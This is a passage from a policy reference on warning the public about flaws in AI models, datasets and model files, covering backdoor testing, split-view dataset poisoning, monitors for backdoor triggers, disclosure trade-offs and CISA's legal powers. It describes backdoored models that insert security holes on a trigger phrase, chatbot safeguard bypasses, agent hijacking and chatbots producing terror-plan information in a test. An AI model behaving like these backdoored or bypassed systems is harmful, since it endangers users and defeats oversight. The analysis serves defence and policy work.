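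So the second test should be a demonstration that anybody with the file can repeat, rather than another statistical score. Suppose a scanner flags a coding assistant and proposes the phrase "blue harbour" as its trigger. The agency gives the assistant 200 programming tasks, with and without the phrase. With the phrase, 180 of the programs contain the same security hole, and without it only three do. That difference is evidence of a backdoor regardless of how often the scanner is wrong.

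The agency would still need controls. It should try other unusual phrases on the same model, and try "blue harbour" on the model the assistant was fine-tuned from. An experiment in the TrojAI report shows why. Testers looked for a distinctive pattern in the internal activity of a model with a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully". The activity differed from a clean model's in several layers, but the differences also appeared with the harmless word "talkative" and with text containing neither word. Without those controls, the testers might have announced that they had found the backdoor.

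A second laboratory should then repeat the test using the file's hash and the written instructions, and the developer should get a chance to respond. None of this takes long once somebody has a working trigger. If nobody can find one, the agency can question the developer privately, but it shouldn't name the model publicly based on a score alone.

This evidence would justify a warning that a particular file inserts security holes when its input contains a particular phrase. The developer may have collected poisoned web pages in good faith, so to accuse it of planting the backdoor, the agency would also need the poisoned examples and a record of who added them, or similar evidence about who tampered with the weights.

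### What can a warning achieve?

A warning about a dataset can stop some people from downloading it, which matters even for old datasets. PubFig, a collection of celebrity photographs from 2010, still had at least 15 downloads a month in measurements that Carlini and colleagues began in 2022. By then, 6.5% of its images were on expired domains. If a curator corrects or withdraws the list of image links, that protects people who later download it from the official page, but the curator can't change copies that people already have.

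Split-view poisoning makes copies of a dataset harder to deal with, because two copies may contain different pictures. Someone who downloaded LAION-400M before an attacker bought a domain has the original images from that domain, while someone who downloaded it afterwards has the attacker's. A useful warning would therefore list the affected web addresses, the dates on which they served bad pictures and the hashes of those pictures. Users could then delete a few thousand files and keep the rest.

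Many users of a poisoned dataset may not recognise its name. Carlini and colleagues found that people rarely downloaded the largest collections whole and instead used smaller datasets drawn from them. LAION-Aesthetics, for instance, consists almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. A warning that named only LAION-5B could easily miss somebody who had only heard of LAION-Aesthetics, so the agency should list the known subsets too.

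Models that have already learned from poisoned data are the hardest to fix. Reese and colleagues call complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem, because treatment may reduce the danger without eliminating it. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety training failed to remove backdoors, and one form of that training made them harder to detect. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive ordinary further training. The safest remedy is to return to a version of the model from before the poisoning and retrain it without the bad data. This could cost millions of dollars for a large model, and a company that only downloaded the model can't do it.

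Those users can still reduce the risk by blocking the trigger if it is a fixed phrase, although this fails when the attacker can produce new triggers. They can also limit what the model can do, so that an agent with a backdoor like the one in *SilentCall* can't send data to unknown addresses.

A warning that includes examples of the trigger could also let users train a monitor to detect when the backdoor is about to act. Training requires these examples, and most users could only get them from whoever had investigated the backdoor. The TrojAI testers trained simple monitors of this kind on language models' internal activity. The monitors scored 0.935 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored higher when the harmful response came straight after the trigger (0.998) than when it could come anywhere later (0.865).

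Goldwasser and colleagues looked for protection that doesn't depend on detecting the backdoor. An operator can add random noise to every input, which may destroy the attacker's small changes. This works only if the operator knows roughly how large those changes are, and too much noise makes the model useless. A customer who outsources training can also supply the random numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the company followed the agreed method. Such proofs take much more computing than the training itself, and they don't help if the customer relies on the company to choose the method.

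In *Poison in the Well*, Lohn recommends that the US government prepare before an attack by funding research into new attacks, hiring staff who understand the machine learning supply chain, and monitoring who produces and distributes shared datasets, models and software libraries. He also recommends that defence and intelligence agencies list the resources that critical systems use most, and that a trusted repository hold checked copies. His other recommendations include public competitions to improve detection, government teams that practise attacks, grants for basic security work, and international talks on which systems should be off limits. He also recommends keeping the United States dominant in producing and sharing these resources.

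Competitions to detect backdoors have had time to show results, but they haven't yet produced a reliable scanner. In 2021, TrojAI was the only one of its kind that Lohn could find, and it used only simple image models. It later expanded to language models, and its final report still calls them a security crisis. More competitions would be worthwhile, but an agency shouldn't wait for a reliable scanner before issuing warnings.

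The list of critical resources seems more immediately useful. Lohn suggested that even without a repository, the government could publish the hashes of the most important datasets and models so that users can check their copies. Users could then detect a tampered copy of a well-known model without the government accusing anybody, but they could not detect a backdoor that was already in the original.

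## Does publishing a warning help defenders more than attackers?

Publishing a warning about ordinary software probably helps defenders more than attackers, mainly because a fix is usually ready by the time the warning comes out. When nobody can fix the flaw, who benefits more depends on how much users can do to protect themselves and how much attackers learn from the warning.

### Disclosure and attacks on ordinary software

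Supporters of disclosure argue that users can't install a fix or watch for an attack if they don't know about the flaw. They also expect publicity to embarrass slow suppliers into acting. Opponents reply that attackers read advisories too, and that many users are slow to install fixes.

Attacks do increase after publication. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) describes a study by Bilge and Dumitraş of 18 flaws that attackers were using before anyone disclosed them. Records from 11 million computers showed that these attacks had lasted 312 days on average before disclosure. Afterward, the volume of attacks grew by as much as 100,000 times. This growth is not a decisive argument for silence, because the starting numbers were probably tiny, since attackers tend to save a secret flaw for a few valuable targets, and those targets had gone most of a year without a warning.

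Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also cite a study of 75,807 CVE IDs in which Householder and colleagues found public exploit code (a working demonstration of an attack) for only about 4%. For those flaws, the median time until the code appeared was two days, so defenders often have to move quickly.

Ransbotham and Mitra (2016), in *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?*, concluded that full disclosure leads to attacks but that the attacks end sooner. It is less clear whether publicity makes suppliers fix flaws faster. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog, plotted US records from 2001 to 2003 and found that the raw figures didn't fit the popular belief that it does. The comparison is hard to interpret, though, because people who find flaws may report the most serious ones privately, and suppliers would hurry to fix those anyway.

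In open source software, the fix often becomes public before the warning. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 CVE records with a retrievable fix on GitHub. For 97.1% of them, developers had committed the fix before the CVE record appeared, and the median gap was 18 days. An attacker who compares the old and new code can sometimes work out the flaw, so holding back the advisory may not keep the flaw secret for long. The sample leaves out flaws with no linked fix, which most resemble flaws in models.

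The most useful recent evidence comes from Project Glasswing. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large US organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 of these organisations with Chinese technology firms, which couldn't get the model. Those with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms.

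The Glasswing group disclosed more flaws after the launch, but Mosk found no rise in the number exploited when he compared the group with 26 other large firms outside China. That number should have risen if every published flaw invited attacks. Before and after the launch, the group published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Public exploit code increased by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. One would expect this if attackers have limited capacity and pick the flaws that benefit them most.

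The counts are small, so they rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise. Mosk also had no data on when users installed the fixes. The suppliers he studied fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, and many warnings about flaws that remain unfixed could have quite different results.

### What changes when there is no patch?

*Securing AI*, a CSET brief (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), addresses this problem directly. It describes four ways in which machine learning flaws differ from software flaws and bases its advice on them. The brief predates ChatGPT, and some of its points have held up better than others.

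Vulnerable machine learning models are hard to patch. Faint noise can fool an image classifier, and the winning defense in a competition to prevent this cut the classifier's accuracy from 79% to 62%. The defense required extra training on over a billion images, and attacks still worked more than half the time. Retraining can also be expensive. OpenAI noticed a bug affecting GPT-3, its main language model at the time, but decided it wasn't serious enough to justify retraining, at an estimated cost of $4.6 million.

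Developers now change their models much more often than in 2022, which makes it easier to reduce a flaw in a hosted model. OpenAI had mitigated the ChatGPT bypass by the time CERT/CC's note appeared, and Z.ai replaced GLM-5.2 within two months. Frequent changes help less with adversarial inputs or with open-weight copies that users never replace.

Because patching is hard, Lohn and Hoffman expect many models to be inherently vulnerable, meaning the supplier knows about a weakness and can't or won't remove it. A defence against one attack can even make another easier. It might stop attackers from hiding a tank from a camera, for instance, but help them make tanks appear where there are none. They compare these models to software that its supplier no longer supports, such as the Windows XP machines that left Britain's National Health Service badly exposed to WannaCry in 2017. Telling only the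 supplier about a flaw in such a system does little good, so users need to know too.

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports on an expert workshop that reached a similar view. Participants thought developers would be more likely to leave AI systems with known flaws online if a full patch was impossible. Lohn also co-wrote this report, so the two documents don't independently support each other.

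Flaws can also be specific to one user. Lohn and Hoffman note that a phone that adapts to its owner's face might accept a deceptive picture that every other phone would reject. Musser and colleagues add that some flaws may be short-lived, because some organisations constantly retrain their models on new data. A warning could then be out of date before anyone acts on it.

This is much less true of chatbots, because millions of people may use the same weights, and CERT/CC found in April 2025 that one bypass can work on several companies' services. A warning about a shared flaw is relevant to more users, but it also gives attackers more targets.

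### Are attacks on models still unreliable?

Lohn and Hoffman also argued that published exploits for models are less dangerous than those for software, because they tend to be brittle and fail often. For example, a pattern painted on a mobile missile launcher has to deceive a recognition system from every angle, and a single badly shaded frame can reveal it. Many laboratory demonstrations also assumed that the attacker could get the necessary access.

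This view no longer holds for safeguard bypasses. Anyone who can type can use a publicly known bypass, and in CAISI's 2025 tests these nearly always worked on the DeepSeek models, though they rarely worked on the American ones.

Agent hijacking also succeeded in CAISI's simulations. These were tests by officials and researchers, so they don't establish how often criminals succeed. The AI-related attacks that CISA confirmed in its catalog exploited ordinary software flaws, such as the one in LiteLLM. Attackers may prefer this easier method while it still works. Lohn and Hoffman may still be right about painted patterns and stickers, which require an attacker to control a physical scene.

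Lohn and Hoffman want disclosures to include working proofs of concept more often, because ordinary network scans can't detect model flaws and each user's copy may behave differently. They considered this less risky than publishing software exploits because exploits for models were less useful in practice. That is reasonable for the missile launcher, but for a chatbot bypass written in plain English, the proof of concept is the whole attack. An agency could instead give operators a harmless test for the same weakness, such as putting a made-up password in the model's private instructions and checking whether the method gets the model to reveal it.

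Lohn and Hoffman's other advice has held up better. They recommend informing users and their security managers as well as suppliers, and prioritizing mitigations over patches. A phone's owner can turn off face unlocking or keep sensitive data off the phone, even if the manufacturer never improves the model. But some mitigations are weaker than they look. Lohn and Hoffman suggest more research on preprocessing, which alters an input before it reaches the model, but CERT/CC had warned in 2020 that cleaning up inputs fails against an attacker who expects it.

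### When would a warning reduce harm?

A short formula makes the trade-off clearer. It is an illustration devised for this reference, not an established model. Let p₀ be the probability that an attacker targets a typical user during some period if nobody publishes the flaw, and p₁ the probability if somebody does. After publication, a share a of users act on the warning, and the mitigation they adopt stops a share m of the attacks against them. The warning reduces harm only if

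(1 − a·m)·p₁ < p₀

Suppose half the users act (a = 0.5) and the mitigation stops 60% of attacks (m = 0.6). Then a·m is 0.3, and the warning helps only if p₁ is less than p₀/0.7, which means publication must raise attacks by less than about 43%. If everyone installs a perfect patch, a·m is 1 and the warning helps no matter how much attacks increase.

The same calculation gives very different limits for different kinds of flaw. The values of a and m in the table are guesses.

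| Case | Share of users who act (a) | Share of attacks stopped (m) | Rise in attacks at which the warning starts to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.5 | 0.6 | 43% |
| Malicious model file | 0.4 | 0.95 | 61% |
| Poisoned dataset | 0.4 | 0.6 | 32% |
| Unpatchable weakness shared by four models | 0.125 | 0.3 | 4% |

Anyone who deletes a malicious file before loading it is safe, so m is high. Attacks are unlikely to rise much, because the file's maker already knows how it works and its hash is useless to other attackers. Somebody could copy the malicious code, but similar code is easy to find. A warning would probably help even if few people read it.

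For the poisoned dataset, the value of 0.6 for m is an average. Suppose half of those who act haven't trained a model yet and can delete the bad examples, which stops 90% of attacks. The other half have already trained a model and can only limit what that model does, which stops 30%.

If the poisoning creates a backdoor, the main risk is publishing its trigger. Perhaps only the poisoner knows the trigger before the warning, but afterwards anyone could use it against models already trained on the data. An agency could first publish the affected web addresses and hashes and give the trigger to developers privately. This would only delay attackers, because anyone with a copy of the dataset could look up the bad examples and might work out the trigger from them. A backdoor that needs a secret key is different, because a warning about it doesn't reveal the key.

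Suppose a method works on four equally popular models but the warning names only one. If half of that model's users act, only an eighth of all the users at risk have responded. Attackers can still try the method on the other three models, whose users haven't been warned. A detailed public description could easily raise attacks by more than 4%, unless the method is already circulating. CAISI used publicly known bypasses in its DeepSeek tests, so attackers probably learned very little from its report. For a new method, the agency could name all the affected models and describe the effect and the mitigations without giving the wording of the attack.

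The formula leaves out how long attacks last. If publication doubles the rate of attacks but they last a third as long, the total falls by a third even if nobody takes precautions. Ransbotham and Mitra's finding therefore supports disclosure, but probably only where something, such as a patch, ends the attacks. A model that can't be patched could stay under heavier attack for as long as people use it.

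### When governments keep flaws secret

A government may also want to keep a flaw for its own use, and it decides whether to disclose the flaw through an equities review. GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, and its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published their process in November 2018. They acknowledged that they sometimes keep a flaw secret because they judge that secrecy better serves national security.

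The UK process starts from a presumption in favour of disclosing flaws, according to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* from IPCO, the office that oversees the use of surveillance powers. Cases go through a panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies and a board that can include other departments. A committee chaired by the NCSC's chief executive oversees the process and can consider cases the board refers to it. To keep a flaw secret, GCHQ must find a "clear and overriding national security benefit", according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*. ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* reports that officials review every decision within twelve months.

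Under the criteria published by Tech Monitor, officials consider a flaw's intelligence value and the risk of leaving it open. They ask how likely somebody else is to find and exploit it, what damage that could do, and whether users could protect themselves without a patch, for example by changing a setting. The last question is useful for models because it makes a mitigation a reason to disclose. But Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, accepted secrecy when disclosure could make a product's users less safe. Officials could apply that exception to the shared weakness in the table.

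Another UK rule could exclude many model flaws from disclosure. Lohn and Hoffman report that the UK doesn't disclose flaws in software that is unsupported or "vulnerable-by-design", on the grounds that fixing one flaw in such a product brings no security benefit. If GCHQ discovered a printed pattern that fools most image classifiers, it could decide that classifiers are vulnerable by design and tell nobody. That reasoning is sound if the only purpose of disclosure is to get a fix, but a hospital or carmaker that knew about the pattern could also add a second check.

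A backdoor in one downloaded model shouldn't fall under this rule, because replacing the file solves the problem. It would go through the ordinary process, where its value for spying would count against disclosure. A trigger is also harder to keep secret than a software exploit, since it may be a phrase short enough to memorise.

The United States has its own Vulnerabilities Equities Process. According to Lohn and Hoffman, US policy expects suppliers to patch the flaws the government discloses, though it acknowledges other mitigations. That expectation suits a bug in the software that loads model files but not the printed pattern, and reviewers who see no patch coming might conclude that disclosure would achieve little. Lohn and Hoffman recommend that reviewers consider mitigations first, which would strengthen the case for telling users.

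Critics doubt that such reviews are impartial. In *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a technology industry group, welcomed the UK's openness but objected that nearly all the decision-makers seemed to come from the intelligence community. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made the more practical objection that the WannaCry attackers had used exploits stolen from the NSA. Levy replied that if the NCSC were separate from GCHQ, the intelligence agencies would still look for flaws, but the NCSC would have less say in what happened to the flaws they found.

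The UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) found in 2019 that GCHQ was making careful decisions about individual flaws, but questioned how far it assessed their combined risk over time. Combined risk matters a lot for models because several secret flaws in one popular open-weight model could expose thousands of derivative models, even if each decision to keep a flaw secret looked reasonable alone. The commissioner's oversight of these decisions was voluntary until December 2022, when it gained a basis in law.

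### Silence, private notice or publication

Withholding a warning makes most sense when a flaw affects many models, nobody can reduce the danger and few attackers know about it. A warning would then frighten users and teach attackers about the flaw. But secrecy only helps until someone else discovers the flaw, and AI is making such rediscovery more common.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the time suppliers have to fix flaws before the company publishes them. From January 2027 they will have 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, instead of 90, because when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Suppliers can agree on a longer timetable for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. The policy concerns flaws in code, but a chatbot bypass that a person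 found by trying out sentences seems at least as easy to rediscover.

When one company controls the model, private notice can provide most of the benefit of a warning with much less risk. OpenAI could protect every ChatGPT user by changing its own servers. If CERT/CC had published the ChatGPT bypass on the first day, users could have tried it but not fixed it. Private notice also gives a developer time to show that a report is wrong before it causes embarrassment.

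The developer of an open-weight model may not know who has copies. Officials could privately notify large companies and government departments, but a small clinic that downloaded the model would stay exposed. A longer list of recipients also makes a leak more likely, and a leak would inform attackers before most defenders. The private notice period can also last a long time. According to Mosk, Anthropic reported that its Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. A deadline prevents a supplier from delaying indefinitely. Anthropic also aims to bring in an outside coordinator if a maintainer hasn't replied after 15 days, and allows only seven days before disclosure when attackers are already using the flaw.

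Publishing a warning is the only practical way to reach everyone who has downloaded a file, and it lets buyers avoid a bad model before they depend on it. The usual objection is that warnings help attackers, but that depends on what they contain. Attackers can do little with a file's hash but a lot with the exact wording of a new bypass.

Warnings can also lead users to overreact. Backdoor scanners raise false alarms, so some warnings could be wrong, but even a correct warning can do damage. A hospital might switch off a useful diagnostic model because of an attack that requires an intruder to tamper with its scans, and the missed diagnoses could harm more patients than the attack. An agency should therefore state what an attacker needs and, where appropriate, advise users to keep the model running. Musser and colleagues point out that attacks are hard to distinguish from ordinary behaviour,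 such as wearing sunglasses in front of a face recognition camera. If an agency published an advisory about every such case, people would soon stop reading them.

Companies could also misuse warnings. A developer that charges for its model would benefit from a warning about a free competitor, and could time a report to spoil the competitor's launch. The flaw might still be real, so rejecting reports from rivals would leave users worse off. The agency can ask people who report flaws to declare their interests, reproduce the flaw itself and give the accused developer a chance to reply. It should also test comparable models, because if a warning named only one of four affected models, customers would switch to the other three, which have the same flaw.

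Political misuse would be harder to detect. The price comparisons in CAISI's DeepSeek report have given readers a reason to suspect CAISI's motives. An agency can publish its test methods and apply them to domestic models, so that foreign researchers can check the results. But a government could also protect a favoured company by keeping quiet about flaws in its models, and outsiders might never learn that the flaws existed.

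## What legal authority do US agencies have to warn?

CISA can already warn the public about many flaws in models, datasets and model files, and it can name the product. It has much less power to demand information. It can order a model's removal only from the systems of federal civilian agencies.

| Act | Main legal basis | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing general guidance | 6 U.S.C. 652 and 659 | Private companies don't have to follow it |
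| Naming a flawed product | 6 U.S.C. 659 | The flaw has to be a cybersecurity matter |
| Demanding information | 6 U.S.C. 659(p) | CISA can ask only who owns a vulnerable system |
| Ordering removal | 44 U.S.C. 3553 | The order binds only federal civilian agencies |

### Guidance and named warnings

Section 652 of title 6 of the U.S. Code, *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency*, requires CISA's director to provide security education and training inside and outside the government. The Secretary of Homeland Security, who oversees CISA, can also recommend measures to protect critical infrastructure, such as power, banking and telephone systems. These powers are ample authority for general guidance like CISA's advice on AI agents.

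The main statute for warnings about particular products is section 659 of the U.S. Code, *National cybersecurity and communications integration center*, which covers the part of CISA that exchanges security information with the rest of the country. One of the center's functions is to share information about "cybersecurity risks, incidents, analysis, and warnings" with federal and non-federal entities. Congress didn't mention naming products, but a warning without the product's name would rarely be useful, and CISA regularly names software in its KEV catalog.

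CISA probably does not have to wait for a request before it shares a warning. A company could argue otherwise by pointing to section 655, the U.S. Code's *Enhancement of Federal and non-Federal cybersecurity*, under which CISA provides warnings about critical systems to their private owners "upon request". But section 659 has the same condition for technical assistance and not for sharing warnings, which suggests that Congress left the condition out on purpose.

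Since December 2021, Section 659 has also allowed CISA to publish steps for mitigating vulnerabilities, including those that exist because a supplier no longer supports its product. Lohn and Hoffman compared models that can't be patched to unsupported software, which this provision covers. CISA could tell hospitals how to limit the damage from a weakness in a diagnostic model even if the developer had gone out of business.

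CISA doesn't have to coordinate disclosure of a particular flaw or warn the public about it. The Department of Homeland Security "may" adopt procedures for coordinated disclosure, and CISA's director has "sole and unreviewable discretion" over whom the agency's cybersecurity centre helps or informs. If CISA didn't respond to a researcher's report about a backdoored model, a court would therefore probably refuse to make the agency publish it.

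Other official bodies with even less formal power can also name products. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress and doesn't regulate AI companies, reported on a test of four chatbots. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), GAO found that all four produced information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack.

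### Does the law cover weights and datasets?

CISA's authority depends partly on definitions in section 650, the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024). Congress wrote them with ordinary computer systems in mind, and they don't mention machine learning. A "security vulnerability" is "any attribute of hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help someone defeat a security control, which is a safeguard against unauthorised attempts to harm an information system or its information.

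Section 650 does not define "software". A court would probably see a model in use as software, because it is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights. A company could still cite NVIDIA's description of weights as static numbers to argue that they are data and so can't have a vulnerability in the legal sense. The word "software" would be harder to apply to a file of weights that nobody has loaded, and harder still to apply to a dataset.

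A dataset or a file of weights isn't naturally an "information system" either. Section 650 takes its basic definition of that term from title 44 and adds industrial control systems. A server that runs a chatbot should qualify easily, but the weights on its disk look more like information that the system stores.

CISA's power to warn extends beyond vulnerabilities in systems to "cybersecurity risks", which include threats to both information and information systems. A dataset on a company's server and a file of weights are both information, so CISA can warn about tampering with either without first showing that it is software.

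The definition of a vulnerability is harder to apply to the purpose of the attack. Some models are security controls, such as a face recognition model that decides who may enter a laboratory or a filter that blocks malicious email. A backdoor that lets an intruder past one fits the definition closely, as does a flaw that lets a stranger hijack an agent and read its user's files.

A chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a weapon protects the public rather than an information system, so bypassing it may not defeat a "security control". Congress also excluded from "cybersecurity risk" any action that solely violates consumer terms of service. A user who persuades a chatbot to give a forbidden answer may have only violated those terms. If the same prompt made an email assistant reveal a customer's messages, the exclusion wouldn't apply.

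On a strict reading, CISA's authority is weakest for the kind of bypass CERT/CC described in its two 2025 notes on chatbots. CISA sponsored both notes, so it evidently didn't see this as an obstacle. CERT/CC is also part of a university, which can publish research without relying on CISA's statute. CISA could better defend a warning it issued itself against a company's challenge if it could show that the bypass also exposed data or gave access to a system.

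Adversarial inputs are a borderline case. Someone who alters a stop sign doesn't access the car's computer and may not defeat any security control. But the altered sign makes the car's system record something false, which arguably harms the integrity of its information. CISA could make a reasonable case for a warning, especially if the weakness affected vehicles that emergency services use.

CISA can warn only about risks that result from unauthorised acts, such as modifying information without permission, and some data poisoning may not qualify. Breaking into a curator's server and changing the dataset is plainly unauthorised. In split-view poisoning, though, the attacker changes only the pictures on a website whose domain he has bought. CISA could argue that this is still unauthorised, because he was trying to corrupt other people's models without permission. That seems a fair reading,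 though an opponent could dispute it.

The law is less clear about propaganda that ends up in training data. Section 650's definition of a "cybersecurity threat" excludes conduct protected by the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech. Someone who publishes misleading articles hoping that a developer will collect them might rely on that exclusion. Backdoor examples that make a model leak passwords would be much harder to defend as speech.

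Malicious model files cause few of these problems because they attack the computer that opens them. The information that companies can share with CISA, as defined in Section 650, includes methods of getting a legitimate user to defeat a security control "unwittingly", which is close to the Mir2k trick.

| Flaw | Is it within CISA's power to warn? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in a model file | Yes | It attacks the computer that loads the file |
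| Backdoor that admits intruders or leaks data | Yes | It defeats a security control |
| Poisoned dataset | Probably | It corrupts information, but the attacker may have changed only his own web pages |
| Altered road sign | Arguably | The car's system records something false, but nobody has broken into it |
| Bypass that only produces forbidden answers | Doubtful | It may harm no information system and break only the terms of service |

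### What can CISA demand to know?

CISA can subpoena information only to identify and notify the owner of a vulnerable system, which its *Subpoena Process* calls a "narrow purpose". The agency must have found a specific vulnerability in a system on the internet, have reason to believe the system relates to critical infrastructure, and be unable to work out who owns it.

Suppose CISA finds a control system online that seems to belong to a water company and runs a backdoored model. If CISA had only the system's internet address, it could subpoena the internet provider to learn who owns it. If the provider refused, CISA could ask the Attorney General to enforce the subpoena in court. Once CISA identified the owner, it would have seven days to tell them about the subpoena and the flaw. The owner wouldn't have to reply or fix anything.

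Each subpoena can cover at most 20 devices or systems, and Congress excluded home computers, phones and other personal devices. CISA therefore couldn't use this power to get a list of everyone who had downloaded the Mir2k files. It also couldn't make a developer hand over its training data, its test results or the weights of a hosted model, although an investigator would often need these to confirm a backdoor.

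If an organisation that must report serious cyber incidents fails to do so, CISA has a separate power to ask it for information and, if that doesn't work, issue a subpoena, according to the copy of section 681d in PolicyRisk's *Title 6, Domestic Security*. CISA could learn this way that a flawed model had contributed to a break-in. The power is less useful for prevention, because a company that finds a backdoor in its own testing may not have had an incident.

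### Voluntary reports and the 2015 Act

CISA mostly depends on companies and researchers to volunteer information. Under section 659 it can make information-sharing agreements with any organisation, but it can't compel anyone to enter one.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, called "CISA 2015" in legal commentary but distinct from the agency CISA, gives companies some reasons to cooperate. It limits the liability of companies that share threat information under it and lets them keep the legal privilege that protects confidential advice, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. The shared information is also exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. A developer could therefore tell CISA about a backdoor, and a competitor couldn't obtain the report through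 a records request.

The protection applies to "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures. Section 650 counts a security vulnerability as a cyber threat indicator, so reports about malicious files and most backdoors should qualify. A chatbot bypass that produced only forbidden answers may not meet the definition, so a company that reports one may not be protected.

The Act was still in force on 5 December 2026, but was due to expire on 11 December unless Congress extended it again. It first lapsed from 30 September to 12 November 2025, during a government shutdown, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). It lapsed again for several days after 30 January 2026, and Congress then renewed it until the end of September. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the latest extension,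 to 11 December.

Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the liability protections through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) described the resulting deadlock.

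If the Act lapses, companies can still report flaws, and CISA can still publish warnings, since that power comes from section 659. But a company's lawyers may well advise it to wait before reporting. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine observed that the short renewals already make it hard for companies to know whether they can rely on the protections. Delays in reporting could matter more for models than for ordinary software, because outsiders often can't find a flaw in a hosted model without the developer's help.

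### Orders to remove a model

CISA can issue binding orders to federal civilian agencies. In the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2014), Congress defined a binding operational directive as "a compulsory direction to an agency" to protect federal information and systems. Section 3553 of title 44, *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary*, gives the power to issue these directives to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and CISA exercises it. Such directives set the deadlines for patching flaws in the KEV catalog.

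CISA could act against a malicious model file that has no CVE ID. In a simple directive, it could give agencies the file's hash and tell them to search their computers, delete any copies and report back. CISA could also do the search itself, because section 3553 authorises it to hunt for threats in federal systems with or without an agency's permission.

CISA can act faster by issuing an emergency directive if a threat or vulnerability is "known or reasonably suspected" and poses a substantial threat to an agency's information security. A public accusation should meet a higher standard of proof. Suppose a scanner flags a model that helps a federal office process benefit claims, and tests of the suspected trigger are still under way. CISA might reasonably order the office to disconnect the model for two weeks, even though the evidence wouldn't justify telling the public that the model has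 a backdoor.

An emergency directive must state its reasons and duration. CISA must also choose the least intrusive way of securing the agency's systems and keep the directive in force for as short a time as practicable. If disconnecting an AI agent from sensitive files were enough, these rules would favour that over banning its model completely.

Emergency directives can cover systems that a contractor runs for an agency. A company that operates a chatbot for a federal department might have to replace the model behind it, but could keep using that model for its private customers. Neither kind of directive applies to national security systems or to certain military and intelligence systems, so a model that CISA had ordered every civilian department to remove could stay in use at the Pentagon unless defence officials removed it themselves.

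CISA can't give similar orders to private companies. When Congress expanded the agency's powers in 2014 and 2021, it stated that the changes gave no new authority to regulate the cybersecurity of private critical infrastructure. Congress added in 2021 that private entities don't have to implement CISA's recommendations. A hospital can therefore keep using a diagnostic model after CISA has advised against it.

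Congress can also single out a product by law. In December 2022 it gave the White House budget office 60 days to develop standards requiring agencies to remove TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, from their devices. It could do the same for a model, but passing a statute would usually take far too long to deal with a malicious file. Banning a developer's products is also a blunt response to a flaw in one version, since the developer may release a fixed version within weeks.

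### What did the executive orders change?

President Trump has issued two executive orders that bear on these powers. The earlier one, Executive Order 14306 of June 2025, gave the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence until 1 November 2025 to include "AI software vulnerabilities and compromises" in their existing processes for managing vulnerabilities (Federal Register, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity*, 2025). This was to cover tracking, responding to and reporting incidents, and sharing signs that an attacker had compromised an AI system.

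It is unclear whether they met the deadline. CISA has since added several flaws in AI software to its KEV catalog, but it had already added one in Langflow a month before the order, so the later entries are poor evidence that the order changed anything. The phrase "AI software vulnerabilities" is also ambiguous, so an official could comply by tracking bugs in tools like Langflow without ever considering a backdoor in a model's weights. The order doesn't require the departments to publish warnings.

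Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 has a weaker legal basis than the 2025 order, in which Trump cited several statutes, including one on economic emergencies. In the 2026 order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he cited only the Constitution and laws of the United States in general. A president can tell agencies how to use the powers Congress has given them, but an executive order can't create a new power to demand information from private companies.

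Trump's executive order told CISA to issue binding directives to civilian agencies, which Congress had already authorised it to do. The next day CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said it would issue one within the week, according to The Record's *CISA directive for AI executive order to be released this week*. But companies can choose whether to join the order's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the White House launched in July as Gold Eagle, according to Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). The order also states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

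That section could make some warnings harder to publish. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. If government testers found a serious flaw during those 30 days, they could tell the developer, but these requirements might prevent them from telling anyone else. Officials could avoid this by negotiating an exception for flaws that remain after the model's release.

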